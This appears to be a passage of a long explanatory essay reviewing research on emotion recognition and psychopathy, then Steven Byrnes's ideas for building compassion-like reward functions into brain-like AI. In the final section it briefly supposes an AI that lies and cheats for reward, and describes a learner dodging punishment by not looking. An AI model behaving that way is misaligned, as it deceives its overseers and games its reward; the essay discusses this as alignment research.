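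Dawel and colleagues tested whether the deficits were *restricted* to certain emotions and found that they were not. The deficits can still be selective, which here means larger for fear even if also present for happiness. Among the young, the effects were greatest for fear, which suggests that the deficits were uneven, at least in that group. So the title *Not just fear and sadness* is accurate, but it doesn't contradict the claim that people high in psychopathy have the most trouble with fear.

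Of the four meta-analyses, Marsh and Blair's most directly tests for a fear deficit beyond a general impairment. Wilson, Juodis and Porter mainly compared verbal tasks with others, and the La Trobe analysis has only one effect and nothing to compare it to. The best evidence for a specific fear deficit therefore comes from the meta-analysis whose participants were antisocial but not necessarily psychopathic.

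Many researchers already have the data for a better test. For each study, one would subtract the average deficit for the other emotions from the fear deficit, calculate the standard error of this difference from individual participants' scores, and then pool the differences across studies. Participants' answers would also need correcting for response bias.

### How small is a deficit of 0.24?

The La Trobe researchers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true deficit varies from study to study and estimates its average. A study's weight is 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of its result and τ is the standard deviation of the true deficits. Suppose τ is 0.2. A study with 20 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.32 and a weight of 7, while a study with 100 in each group has a standard error of about 0.14 and a weight of 17. If τ were zero, the larger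 study would count about five times as much as the smaller one. Here it counts only about two and a half times as much, because even a very precise study provides information about only one of the true deficits.

The published interval, −0.41 to −0.06, is for the average deficit, and the deficit in a new study could easily fall outside it. If the 13 studies are treated as equally precise, the width of the interval and the I² of 37% imply a τ of about 0.2. A new study's true deficit would then probably lie between −0.7 and 0.2. This calculation is rough, but it shows why well-conducted studies can disagree. The La Trobe paper mentions one study in which offenders high in psychopathy got 50% of faces right, against 71% for those lowest in it, and another in which prisoners with high and low PCL-R scores did equally well.

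The interval around the average may also be too narrow. When a study had several comparison groups, the researchers calculated a separate effect for each. If two of these effects share a group, the same people are counted twice, which makes the average look more precise than it is.

The researchers also looked for publication bias, the tendency of studies without significant results to stay unpublished. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, showed no sign of it (p = 0.89), although with so few studies the test would miss moderate bias. They calculated that it would take 37 missing studies with no significant effect to make the pooled result non-significant. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who devised this calculation, suggested as a rule of thumb that a result is safe if this number exceeds five times the number of studies plus ten. For 13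 studies that threshold is 75, about twice their figure of 37.

If g = −0.24 is accurate, the difference is small and the two groups mostly overlap. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the curves share about 90% of their area, and about 59 in 100 people in the comparison group would score above the average person high in psychopathy. Group membership would account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. On a hypothetical test with 20 faces and a standard deviation of 4, the groups' average scores would differ by about one face.

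The same number also gives the chance that a random person high in psychopathy will score lower than a random person from the other group. The difference between their scores has a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because both scores vary. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.17, which corresponds to a probability of 57% on a normal curve, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At the two ends of the published interval, the probability would be 52% and 61%.

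Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes researchers who worry that courts may justify more restrictive sentences by assuming that a person with a high psychopathy rating lacks empathy. Recognition scores give little support for that assumption about an individual, but they don't refute it either, because they measure only one part of empathy.

*Meta-analysis of emotion recognition deficits in major depressive disorder* (Dalili, Penton-Voak and colleagues, 2014) pooled 22 samples and found that depressed people also recognised emotions less well than others (g = −0.16, interval −0.25 to −0.07). This interval overlaps heavily with the one for psychopathy. Depressed people aren't known for hurting others without remorse, so a small general deficit in labelling faces can't be what makes psychopathy distinctive. Depression may also contribute to some of the psychopathy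 results, since eight of the 13 studies in the La Trobe analysis didn't report participants' other conditions.

The true difference may be larger than 0.24. Dawel and colleagues found that the tests used in this field often have poor internal consistency, meaning that a person's scores on different parts of the same test don't agree well. This random error widens the spread of scores, which shrinks g. If half the variation in a test's scores were error, a true difference of 0.34 would show up as 0.24. Many of the "high psychopathy" groups also averaged below the usual PCL-R cut-off, and a more extreme group might do worse. Even a difference of 0.34 would be between small and medium by the usual convention.

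A defender of Blair's theory could argue that even a small deficit on a test matters, because a child sees other people in distress thousands of times and slightly weaker reactions might add up. That is possible, and the swing example shows how a weak reaction can leave a child undeterred. But the large difference in that example was in feeling. Sam's reaction to crying was a fifth as strong as Tom's, and he may have had no trouble naming the expression on Mia's face. The argument therefore depends on how people feel when they see distress, and average labelling scores can't provide evidence of that.

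### Psychopathy or antisocial behaviour?

Blair's theory concerns emotional coldness rather than crime in general, so it implies that psychopathic offenders should recognise distress less well than other offenders do. Blair himself made that comparison with Marsh, and they found no difference between psychopathic and non-psychopathic antisocial people, which is awkward for the theory. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues likewise describe the 2007 result as unaffected by psychopathic traits.

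The failure to find a difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. The comparison probably drew on fewer studies than the main result did, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3. Antisocial groups also include people with some psychopathic traits who fall short of the cut-off, so the comparison is between people who differ by degree, such as offenders who score 32 and offenders who score 22.

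The later meta-analyses don't settle the question either. The La Trobe analysis compares adults high in psychopathy with adults who have little or none, and the comparison groups include both other offenders and people with no criminal record. Only a comparison with other offenders holds criminality roughly constant. If the deficit were −0.40 against people with no criminal record and −0.08 against other offenders, an even mix of the two comparisons would give −0.24, and most of that would reflect offending, or the poverty, poor schooling or drug use that often comes with it.

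The other way to separate coldness from antisocial conduct is to compare the two groups of PCL-R traits. Dawel and colleagues tried this, but the available data limited how far a meta-analysis could separate them. According to Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues, difficulty working out what other people feel, which researchers usually test by asking participants to label emotions, has appeared more often with lifestyle and antisocial traits. Weaker sharing of other people's feelings has appeared more often with interpersonal and affective traits. If that pattern is right, recognition tests mostly pick up the lifestyle and antisocial traits, while Blair's theory concerns the emotional ones. Those would show up as weak arousal at the sight of distress, which some of his own studies report and which a labelling test doesn't measure.

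The claim that psychopathy impairs the recognition of fear and sadness more than other emotions holds only in part. Both meta-analyses of psychopathy that report separate emotions found that people high in psychopathy label fearful and sad faces somewhat less accurately than others do. Both also found a deficit for happiness, which is not a distress cue. The evidence for a disproportionate deficit is strongest for fear, which had the largest deficit among antisocial people in general and among young people with psychopathic traits. For adults high in psychopathy, no meta-analysis has shown that the fear deficit is reliably larger than the others. The evidence for sadness is weaker still, because it came second to fear in the meta-analysis most favourable to Blair, and none of the four meta-analyses has shown a larger deficit for sadness than for happiness.

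## What explains the poorer recognition?

Pooled recognition scores can't show why someone misidentifies an expression. A boy who calls a frightened face "surprised" may have been unable to make out the expression, or he may have chosen the wrong word for it. He may also have been looking at the mouth, or the face may have meant so little to him that he hardly took it in. His score is the same in each case. Individual studies can help, because some researchers also tested intelligence, tracked eye movements, or recorded muscle and brain responses.

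### Difficulty, words and general ability

The simplest explanation is that some expressions are harder to recognise, and a group that is slightly worse at everything would fall furthest behind on those. A 2009 study by Fairchild and colleagues can be used to check this. It split 77 boys with conduct disorder by their average score, from 1 to 4, on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. Boys who scored above 2.5 were worse than the others at recognising fear (r = 0.34), sadness (0.37) and surprise (0.31), all medium effects. Differences for anger, disgust and happiness were not reliable.

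A hypothetical calculation shows what we would expect if the emotions differed only in how hard they are to recognize. Suppose a boy labels a face correctly when the clue he gets from it is strong enough, and clue strength follows a bell curve across faces. Suppose also that boys high in psychopathic traits get clues that are 0.3 standard deviations weaker, whatever the emotion. The table starts from the accuracy of the comparison boys, who had no conduct disorder, and compares the resulting loss with the differences that Fairchild and colleagues found.

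| Expression | Accuracy of comparison boys | Loss if every clue were weaker | Difference between boys high and low in psychopathic traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 98% | 2 points | Not reliable (p = 0.14) |
| Sadness | 91% | 6 points | r = 0.37 |
| Surprise | 86% | 8 points | r = 0.31 |
| Fear | 83% | 9 points | r = 0.34 |
| Disgust | 74% | 11 points | Not reliable (p = 0.20) |
| Anger | 74% | 11 points | Not reliable (p = 0.07) |

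The last two columns use different units, so only their order is comparable, and that order doesn't fit the difficulty explanation. If difficulty explained the poorer recognition, the largest differences would be for anger and disgust, the hardest expressions on this test. The largest difference was for sadness, which the comparison boys found easier than anything except happiness. Fairchild and colleagues also reject the explanation because different groups of patients have trouble with different emotions on the same test: disgust in Huntington's disease, anger after damage to the ventral striatum (a region deep in the brain), and fear after damage to the amygdala. As in the comparisons discussed earlier, though, nobody tested whether the difference for fear was reliably larger than the difference for anger.

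General ability doesn't explain the result either. The average IQ was 94.1 in the boys high in psychopathic traits and 95.7 in the others, and the two groups did about equally well at matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, a test that requires no emotion words. They also had similar numbers of conduct disorder symptoms, 6.6 and 6.8. So the groups differed in recognition even though they showed roughly equal amounts of antisocial behaviour, as Blair's theory requires. Marsh and Blair's pooled comparison did not find such a difference.

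The r of 0.34 may be an overestimate. It corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations, three times the pooled deficit of 0.24, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. The result was also weaker when Fairchild and colleagues split the boys by callousness, lack of emotion and lack of remorse alone. Neither the difference in fear recognition (p = 0.05) nor the difference in sadness recognition (p = 0.02) then met their significance threshold of 0.008. If emotional coldness causes the deficit, the questions about coldness should have predicted it at least as well as the whole questionnaire, though they may have done worse only because a shorter scale measures less precisely.

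The same group then tested girls. *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects* (Fairchild, Stobbe and colleagues, 2010) compared 25 girls with conduct disorder and 30 without. Within the conduct disorder group, those high in psychopathic traits were much worse at recognising sadness (r = 0.53) and not reliably worse at any other emotion, including fear. This is compatible with the result in boys, because in a group of 25 an effect had to reach nearly 0.5 to meet the researchers' threshold, so a fear deficit as large as the boys' would have gone undetected. The small sample also makes the sadness estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.75.

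Other researchers have found no deficit in recognition. Glass and Newman reported in 2006 that psychopathic offenders recognised facial emotion as well as other offenders did. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* reports a null result from a larger sample of 261 German men, made up of 86 non-offenders, 95 offenders low in psychopathy and 80 high in it. The men labelled 304 short clips as angry, happy, sad or neutral by pressing a key. Accuracy on sad faces was 88%, 87% and 88% respectively in the three groups.

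That result is a problem for the idea that verbal answers produce the deficit, because these men had to choose a word every time. Offenders took longer to answer than non-offenders, but the men high in psychopathy were slower than other offenders only on neutral faces. The test had only four labels and no fearful faces, so it may have been too easy to reveal a verbal difficulty. It also can't show whether these men would have confused fear with surprise.

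Kyranides, Christofides and Çetin (2022), in *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition*, showed 110 students 48 one-second clips of actors expressing happiness, sadness, anger, fear, pain or no emotion. Students high in psychopathic traits were slightly less accurate overall, at 88.4% against 91.5%, a difference of about one and a half clips. Kyranides and colleagues had expected these students to have trouble with fear, sadness and pain in particular, but there was no sign that the gap depended on the emotion.

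Kyranides and colleagues mention lower general mental ability as one explanation for such general deficits, but they could not check it because they gave the students no intelligence test. They did check alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings that overlaps somewhat with psychopathy. Someone who can't tell whether he is afraid or just tense might have the same trouble with other people. But students high in alexithymic traits labelled the clips as accurately as the rest (p = 0.58), and the gap between students high and low in psychopathic traits remained when the analysis included both sets of traits.

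This would be stronger evidence if the students' scores had been more extreme. Kyranides and colleagues divided them at the median, so half counted as high on each measure. The "high" alexithymia group averaged 49 on a scale where 61 is the usual cut-off. The "high" psychopathy group averaged about 2.1 per question on a short version of the questionnaire that Fairchild and colleagues used in their study of boys, where most of these students would have counted as low. Alexithymia could still matter in prisons.

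Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, asked whether the disagreement comes from the measures. They showed 227 adults 160 videos of faces changing from neutral to a weak or strong expression. Participants correctly identified 62.5% of the strong fearful expressions and 49.8% of the weak ones, so the test was hard enough for a deficit to show. Psychopathic traits were not reliably related to accuracy for any emotion at either strength.

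Their questionnaire deliberately leaves out criminal and antisocial behaviour. If recognition problems are mainly linked to the antisocial side of psychopathy, as Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues' review suggests, a measure that excludes that side should show little relationship with recognition, as this one did. However, the pooled deficit of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12, which a study of 227 people would miss more often than not. The result rules out a large deficit in these adults but doesn't conflict with the meta-analyses.

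### Looking at the eyes

According to *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, the most useful clue for telling fear from other expressions is the widened eyes, which expose more of the white. An observer who looks at the mouth instead sees that it is open, but surprised people also open their mouths. Mark Dadds and his colleagues have argued that children with psychopathic traits recognize fear poorly because they look too little at the eyes.

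Their first experiment, in 2006, used boys from the general population and changed only the instructions. *Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* gives the main figures. When the boys received no instruction about where to look, those with more callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognising fear (r = −0.36). The correlation disappeared when the experimenters told them to look at the eyes (r = 0.05) and came back when they told them to look at the mouth (r = −0.24). Those instructions should not have helped boys who couldn't recognise fear at all or who lacked the word for it.

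In *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008), Dadds and colleagues then used an eye tracker to record where 100 boys, aged about 12 on average, looked of their own accord. Boys high in psychopathic traits scored about a tenth lower on fear recognition and looked at the eyes less often and for less time. They did not differ from other boys in how they looked at the mouth. Among the high-trait boys, those whose first look was more often at the eyes recognised fear better (r = 0.50).

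On its own, the eye-tracking result could also mean that recognition guides the gaze. A boy who senses from the corner of his eye that a face is frightened may look at the eyes for that reason. The experiment with instructions makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because the experimenters decided where the boys looked and recognition changed accordingly.

The same remedy works in a woman known as SM, who has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain and has great difficulty recognising fear in faces. Adolphs and colleagues showed in 2005 that she hardly looked at the eyes of faces. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear normally, but she went back to her old habit once the instruction lapsed. She evidently knew what fear looks like without an amygdala, but seems to have needed one to direct her gaze to the part of the face that shows it.

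SM's case brings Dadds's and Blair's theories closer together. If a healthy amygdala directs attention to other people's eyes, a weak one would produce both the poor scores and the averted gaze, which is how Dadds and colleagues interpret their results. The theories still differ about how much looking at the eyes would help. Dadds's theory implies that it gives a child the information he was missing, but on Blair's, even with that information he may find the fear much less unpleasant than other children do. As Sebastian et al. (2013) pointed out, a better score after the instruction to look at the eyes doesn't show whether the amygdala is responding more strongly.

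Evidence from adults suggests that looking less at the eyes isn't enough to impair recognition. Gillespie, Rotshtein and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*, tracked the eyes of men with no history of offending while they labelled faces showing the six basic emotions. Men who were more selfish and uncaring looked at the eyes less often and for less time, but they labelled the faces as accurately as the others. Mowle and colleagues found the same combination in 2019. Adults have had decades to learn what fear looks like around the mouth and brow, which may be why looking less at the eyes affects their recognition less than it affects a twelve-year-old's.

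Studies don't always find this gaze pattern. *Psychopathic Traits Are Associated With Reduced Fixations to the Eye Region* (Dargis, Wolf and Koenigs, 2018) extended it to offenders, reporting that those with stronger psychopathic traits looked less often at the eyes of fearful faces. But *In the eyes of the beholder* reports that people high in callous-unemotional traits looked at the eyes as often as anyone else. That experiment used a visual cue to direct attention to different parts of the face, which may have hidden a difference in where people would look by choice. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues also describe the eye-tracking research on children as mixed, with several studies on each side.

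They also mention work that links trouble recognizing fear and anger to the eyes, and trouble recognizing sadness to the mouth. Averted gaze could then explain why boys with psychopathic traits confuse fear with surprise, but it would not explain well why the girls' only reliable deficit was for sadness.

The psychologist Joseph Newman holds a third theory, that people high in psychopathy concentrate so narrowly on what they are doing that they miss whatever lies outside it, and that the problem has little to do with faces. *Elevated levels of callous unemotional traits* describes an experiment that tested his theory against Blair's and Dadds's. People normally shift their attention to wherever a face is looking or an arrow is pointing. If high-trait people are insensitive to fear, only frightened faces should shift their attention less than usual. If they neglect eyes, the gaze of a face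 with any expression should shift it less. If they ignore whatever their task doesn't require, both gaze and arrows should shift it less.

The 33 adults with high callous-unemotional traits responded less to the cues than the 75 with low traits did, and the difference was the same for frightened faces, other faces and arrows. This favours Newman's theory, which could also explain why he and Glass found no deficit in psychopathic offenders. A narrow focus does no harm in a labelling test because participants are already focusing on the emotion. Outside the laboratory, an attacker intent on a wallet might overlook fear that he could easily identify if asked. The theory has more trouble explaining the studies that did find labelling deficits, because their participants were also concentrating on emotions.

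### Reactions in the muscles, the skin and the brain

The explanations so far concern how people take in a face. Blair's theory is mainly about how the sight of distress then upsets the observer. Researchers have looked for that reaction in several parts of the body.

People tend to copy the expressions they see, often too slightly for anyone to notice, and some psychologists think this copying helps them feel what the other person feels. The German researchers used electrodes to record the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown while 261 participants labelled the clips. They predicted that men high in psychopathy would react less to happy and sad faces but normally to angry ones. The groups did not differ reliably for any of the three expressions. The researchers concluded that their evidence conflicts with Blair's model, and suggested that psychopaths may be unwilling rather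 than unable to empathise.

This is a fair test for happy faces, because everyone's frown muscle relaxed at the sight of a smile. It hardly tests the response to sad faces, because across the whole sample the muscle was no more active for sad or angry faces than for neutral ones, and psychopaths can't be missing a reaction that ordinary men didn't show. The researchers left out fear because no facial muscle responds to it consistently. So the study gives no information about fear and very little about sadness, the two expressions that matter most to the theory.

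Sweating and blinking are hard to fake. Fairchild and colleagues showed the girls in their 2010 study blue and red slides and followed some of the blue ones with a burst of loud noise. Girls without conduct disorder soon sweated more at blue slides than at red ones, even when no noise came. Girls with conduct disorder sweated less at the noise itself and did not learn to react differently to the two colours, although they could say afterwards which colour had come with the noise.

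This resembles what Blair describes in psychopathy, and it helps with a question his theory leaves open, whether such people react too weakly to unpleasant things or learn too little from them. When the researchers excluded the seven girls who had barely reacted to the noise, the remaining sixteen still showed no reliable sign of learning. That hints at a problem with learning itself, though sixteen girls are too few to establish it. Another finding fits Blair's theory less well. Girls high and low in psychopathic traits did equally badly, so the weakness was associated with conduct disorder rather than with those traits, though these subgroups were also small.

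Blinking was more clearly linked to coldness. People blink harder at a sudden noise while they look at something unpleasant. *Emotional and attentional anomalies underlying triarchic psychopathic traits* (2026) reports an experiment that used a phone to film the blinks of 115 adults. The researchers divided psychopathy into boldness, meanness (low empathy, shallow emotion and lack of remorse) and disinhibition (poor self-control). Meaner participants blinked less hard when the noise came 4.5 seconds into an unpleasant picture, reported less arousal, and scored lower on empathy. Disinhibited participants showed none of these differences. The pictures were unpleasant scenes in general, so the result supports Blair's wider claim about unpleasant things more than his claim about distress cues.

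Brain recordings can show how early a difference in face processing begins. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave called the N170 about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face, when the brain is still putting the features together. Spivey and Drislane (2024), in *Meanness and affective processing*, pooled nine studies with 1,131 participants. Meaner people had smaller N170 waves when they saw fearful faces (r = 0.18), but not reliably smaller ones for angry or happy faces. Boldness and disinhibition made no reliable difference, and meanness made no reliable difference to two later waves.

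This looks like a selective response to fear, found without labels or key presses. But Branchadell, Moltó and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meanness and deficits in facial affect processing* that most of the earlier studies had used only fear, so Spivey and Drislane had far less evidence about anger and happiness. Branchadell and colleagues recorded the N170 in 119 students who saw fearful, angry, happy and neutral faces, along with scrambled pictures. Meaner students had smaller waves for every kind of face, including neutral ones, but not for the scrambled pictures. A neutral face is not a distress cue, so the weakness at this stage of processing seems to concern faces in general.

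It is less clear how a smaller wave affects behaviour. The students only watched, and Branchadell told Dolan (2025), in *A core trait of psychopathy has a strange link*, that the experiment did not examine how the waves relate to accuracy in recognising expressions. One experiment that Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues review measured both and found that meanness went with smaller waves for fearful faces and with poorer recognition of moderately fearful ones. Another found larger N170 waves for fearful and happy faces in people who scored high on coldheartedness, the opposite of what one would expect. The waves also do not show why the brain responds less. If mean people look less at the eyes, their brains may have less to respond to.

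Utanğaç and Lander measured emotion recognition and empathy in the same test. Participants saw 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. For each one, they chose the right description of the person's state from four options, then rated how much they empathised from 0 to 9. After adjustment for age and gender, psychopathic traits had almost no relation to choosing correctly (r = −0.04), but people with more of these traits tended to report less empathy (r = −0.35).

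The ratings are still only self-reports. The same participants also completed a questionnaire about how well they understand others. Those with more psychopathic traits rated themselves much worse at it (r = −0.54), but the test with photographs showed no such weakness, and scores on the questionnaire and the test were almost unrelated. If people misjudge how well they understand others, they may also misjudge how much they feel, so it is worth measuring sweating, blinking and brain activity as well.

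Meffert and colleagues (2013), whose study Utanğaç and Lander summarise, directly tested whether unwillingness could be the explanation. They scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders who were watching films of emotional interactions between hands, such as one hand stroking or striking another. Regions that are active when people share another's feelings responded less in these men than in a comparison group, but about as strongly when the researchers asked the men to empathise. Because the films showed hands, the finding may not apply to frightened faces. A brain region can also become active without the person caring about what he sees. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that these men's brains cannot respond at all.

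### Not seen, not attended to, or seen without effect

Each explanation implies something different about Sam, the boy in the earlier example who keeps pushing other children off the swing. Suppose Mia looks frightened this time.

Sam may not see that she is frightened, because he can't tell fear from surprise or because his brain forms a poor picture of her face. If so, he could care about frightened children as much as Tom does and still push her. Telling him "she's scared" should stop him, and training him to read faces might help him permanently. Little evidence supports this as the main explanation. Boys high in psychopathic traits matched faces as well as others did, and adults in several studies could name the emotions. The best evidence for it is the smaller N170 waves, but nobody has yet shown that they lead people to misread faces outside a laboratory.

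Sam may instead be looking at the swing, or at Mia's mouth. If so, he needs to look at her eyes, and a parent can help by saying "look at her face." This explanation has the best support for boys' difficulty recognizing fear, because a simple instruction removed the deficit in an experiment. But it can't be complete. Encouraging a child to think about the victim is close to telling him to look, so if looking were the whole problem, such parenting should help these children most. Yet in the research by Wootton and colleagues, these were the children it did not seem to help.

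Or Sam may see that Mia is frightened and push her anyway because her fear doesn't bother him. He would do well on a recognition test, and neither training him to read expressions nor telling him to look would change what he does. This explanation fits the evidence on adults best. Adults high in psychopathic traits label expressions only slightly worse than others, and often no worse, but they repeatedly report feeling less, and in some experiments their bodies react less. Feeling less doesn't by itself explain why some of them score badly. To explain that, Blair also claims that a face that doesn't arouse the amygdala gets less attention. That requires a link between looking and scoring, which Dadds found in boys but Gillespie did not find in men.

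One person can have more than one of these problems, and two people with the same psychopathy score can have different ones. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* similarly argues that emotional dysfunction in psychopathy in general may arise through several processes instead of a single deficit. Averaged over such a mixed group, the loss of accuracy would be small and would vary between studies, even if some people were severely affected. The meta-analyses did find a small loss that varied from study to study.

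## What would an artificial drive keyed to distress signals consist of?

Tom stops pushing other children because their crying is unpleasant to him. An engineer who wanted a robot to learn the same lesson would have to specify in code what counts as crying and how bad it is. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute has proposed an explanation of how the human brain solves this problem and sketched how programmers might copy it. He is interested in "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would invent technologies and carry out complex projects by learning roughly as a brain does.

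In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has already built such a system, and that it lies and cheats for reward and is indifferent to people's welfare. The programmers can change its reward function however they like, and they ask him what to write. He starts from the human reward function, because it evidently produces compassion in some people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that researchers who borrow ideas from the brain almost all study how rewards affect learning, and almost never what triggers the rewards. He doesn't recommend copying all human drives, since they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking.

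An article in the magazine Asterisk, though sympathetic to Byrnes, argues that his theory of the brain would be of little use for AI safety if developers can reach general intelligence by enlarging language models. But anyone who wants to use reward to train an agent to care about people still has to decide what should trigger the reward.

### How can a built-in circuit recognise a friend's suffering?

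Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala, starts out almost blank and builds up a person's understanding of the world. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its wiring, and it sends out the rewards and punishments that train the learning system.

The steering system can reward eating because it can measure hunger directly, but compassion is harder to explain. Suppose Tom, now grown up, hears from a colleague that his friend Mia has lost her job. A pattern of activity in his cortex represents this news, and he had to learn everything in it, including who Mia is and what a job is. His genes could not specify in advance which neurons would represent Mia's bad luck, so they could not connect those neurons to sorrow, yet he feels it. How learned concepts get connected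 to built-in reactions is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes published his answer online in 2024, and the latest version is a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He argues that everyone is born with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to other people's faces, voices, gaits and touch. These detectors respond to simple patterns, so they make mistakes, just as a built-in spider detector would respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that sat still. When one of the person detectors fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

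The next part is a predictor, a small learning circuit that takes Tom's thoughts as input and predicts whether the flag is about to come on. Whenever the detectors fire while Mia is in the room, the predictor updates to make its later predictions more accurate. Eventually, thinking of Mia is enough to switch the flag on, even when she is far away.

The flag indicates only that Tom is thinking of a person. The circuit works out how she feels from what Tom has learned about his own feelings. Over the years, another predictor has learned which of his thoughts go with displeasure. When the flag comes on, his brain stops attending to his own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling still active in his thoughts is one he associates with Mia. If he has just heard about her job, that feeling is displeasure. The predictor responds as it would to his own displeasure, but because the flag is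 on, the steering system treats the response as information about someone else. The predictor also stops learning at such moments. Otherwise, because Tom himself is comfortable, it would learn to stop linking thoughts of Mia's trouble with displeasure.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he distinguishes it from empathy in the usual sense, which often takes effort and, he thinks, always makes people want to help. The transient kind is involuntary and can also lead people to envy someone's happiness or delight in their misfortune.

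Whether Tom feels sorrow or delight depends on whether he regards Mia as a friend or an enemy. If he regards her as a friend, her displeasure punishes him and her pleasure rewards him. If he regards her as an enemy, the reverse is true. The strength of his reaction depends on arousal, the increase in alertness when he notices her, which Byrnes thinks reflects how much is at stake for him. Someone may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss, yet react much more strongly to the boss's mood.

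Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for what the circuit produces when a friend seems happy or unhappy. If Mia is also thinking about Tom at that moment, as she probably is when she looks him in the eye, the same circuit rewards him for seeming to please her, which Byrnes calls "Approval Reward". For an AI, he suggests fixing the setting permanently at "friend", which would rule out spite. He worries, though, that leaving out a major human emotion could make the AI worse at simulating people who feel it.

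Byrnes's built-in detectors respond to people, and none of them is specific to distress. Tom recognises distress through what he has learned about Mia and her situation, whereas in Blair's theory a child finds crying unpleasant without having learned to. Byrnes mentions a similar possibility for rats, which will free a restrained rat if they are friendly towards it. He thinks his circuit could explain this, but so could a simpler one that makes a happy squeak rewarding to hear. Byrnes's circuit reacts only to what people seem to feel. The steering system has signals for pain and goosebumps but not for things like pension funds, so a harm that Tom doesn't connect with anyone's feelings will not trigger the circuit.

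All of this is a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he is confident about the detectors and predictors and feels "pretty good" about the simulation step, but he calls the compassion circuit itself speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the brain the flag is, and suggests looking for it by finding the cells that detect faces and tracing where their signals go. The Asterisk article cites a 2023 *Nature* paper, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is consistent with the steering system containing a lot of specialised inherited wiring, but it doesn't show that any of the wiring detects other people's feelings.

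### Two reward functions

An engineer could base a social drive on the cue or on the agent's belief about the person. The simplest versions are:

Signal-triggered reward = −k × C

Belief-based reward = k × E

Here k is the strength of the drive, which in Byrnes's circuit would combine the friend setting and arousal. C is the strength of the distress cue the agent's sensors are picking up at that moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strongest). E is the agent's estimate of how the person is faring, from −1 (severe suffering) to 1 (great happiness).

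Suppose k is 10 and a robot is looking at Mia, who is crying hard because she has broken her wrist. If C is 0.8 and E is −0.8, both formulas give −8. Then the door shuts and the robot can no longer see or hear her. C falls to 0, and so does the signal-triggered punishment. The robot still believes her wrist is broken, so E stays at −0.8 and the belief-based punishment stays at −8.

The signal-triggered drive is much easier to build. It needs a detector, which an engineer could train on recordings of people crying or looking frightened, and a rule that turns the detector's output into a number. Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning can supply this kind of component, and says good detectors for human speech probably already exist.

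The belief-based drive needs an agent that understands people well enough to estimate how they are faring, and a way to find that estimate inside the agent so that the reward function can use it. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts as rare in textbook reinforcement learning, where the reward usually depends on the agent's behaviour and the state of the world. Labelling an AI's concepts of emotion is itself a large problem. The agent also has to work out which things around it have interests. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) addresses this earlier step by trying to infer which parts of an environment are agents and what they are trying to do. Most methods for inferring goals start from data in which someone has already identified the agent and its actions.

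Byrnes's circuit combines the two approaches. After learning, it responds to what Tom believes about Mia, as the belief-based formula does. But it can learn to recognise thoughts about people only when people are in front of Tom, so it still depends on signals while it is learning.

### Why generalisation has to happen before the reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why a drive needs more than a detector. Genes can build a circuit that punishes a person when a big spider is in view, but they can't build one that directly detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. The hidden spider is also dangerous, so a useful drive should respond to both.

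Learning fills the gap only temporarily. Someone who has learned to dread visible spiders will at first dread the hidden one too, because the two thoughts have so much in common. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward. Suppose the dread of a hidden spider starts at 6, and each uneventful encounter moves it 30% of the way towards the punishment actually received, which is 0. The dread falls to 4.2, then 2.9, then 2.1, and after five encounters it is at 1. The learner has found that unseen spiders bring no punishment, and that it can avoid punishment from visible ones by closing its eyes.

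The alternative is to generalise upstream, before the brain computes the reward. A predictor that has learned which thoughts go with spiders responds to the thought of a hidden spider, and the steering system treats that response as if it came from the detector. The person then receives a real punishment of, say, 6 for believing that a spider is behind the sofa. This matches the punishment they expected, so the dread stays at 6.

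The same argument applies to a friend in the next room, and it weakens the idea that learned association deters people from wrongs whose victims they can't see. An ordinary reinforcement learner that stole from several empty houses and never met a crying owner would gradually lose its aversion to theft. To keep that aversion, it would need something that continues to punish the thought of the absent victim, and Byrnes's predictor is one candidate.

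However, the predictor could also unlearn this response. If it kept training while Mia was away, thoughts of her would occur without the detectors firing, and it would stop responding to them. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only when the detectors are picking up a real person. At other times it still responds to Tom's thoughts but doesn't change. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

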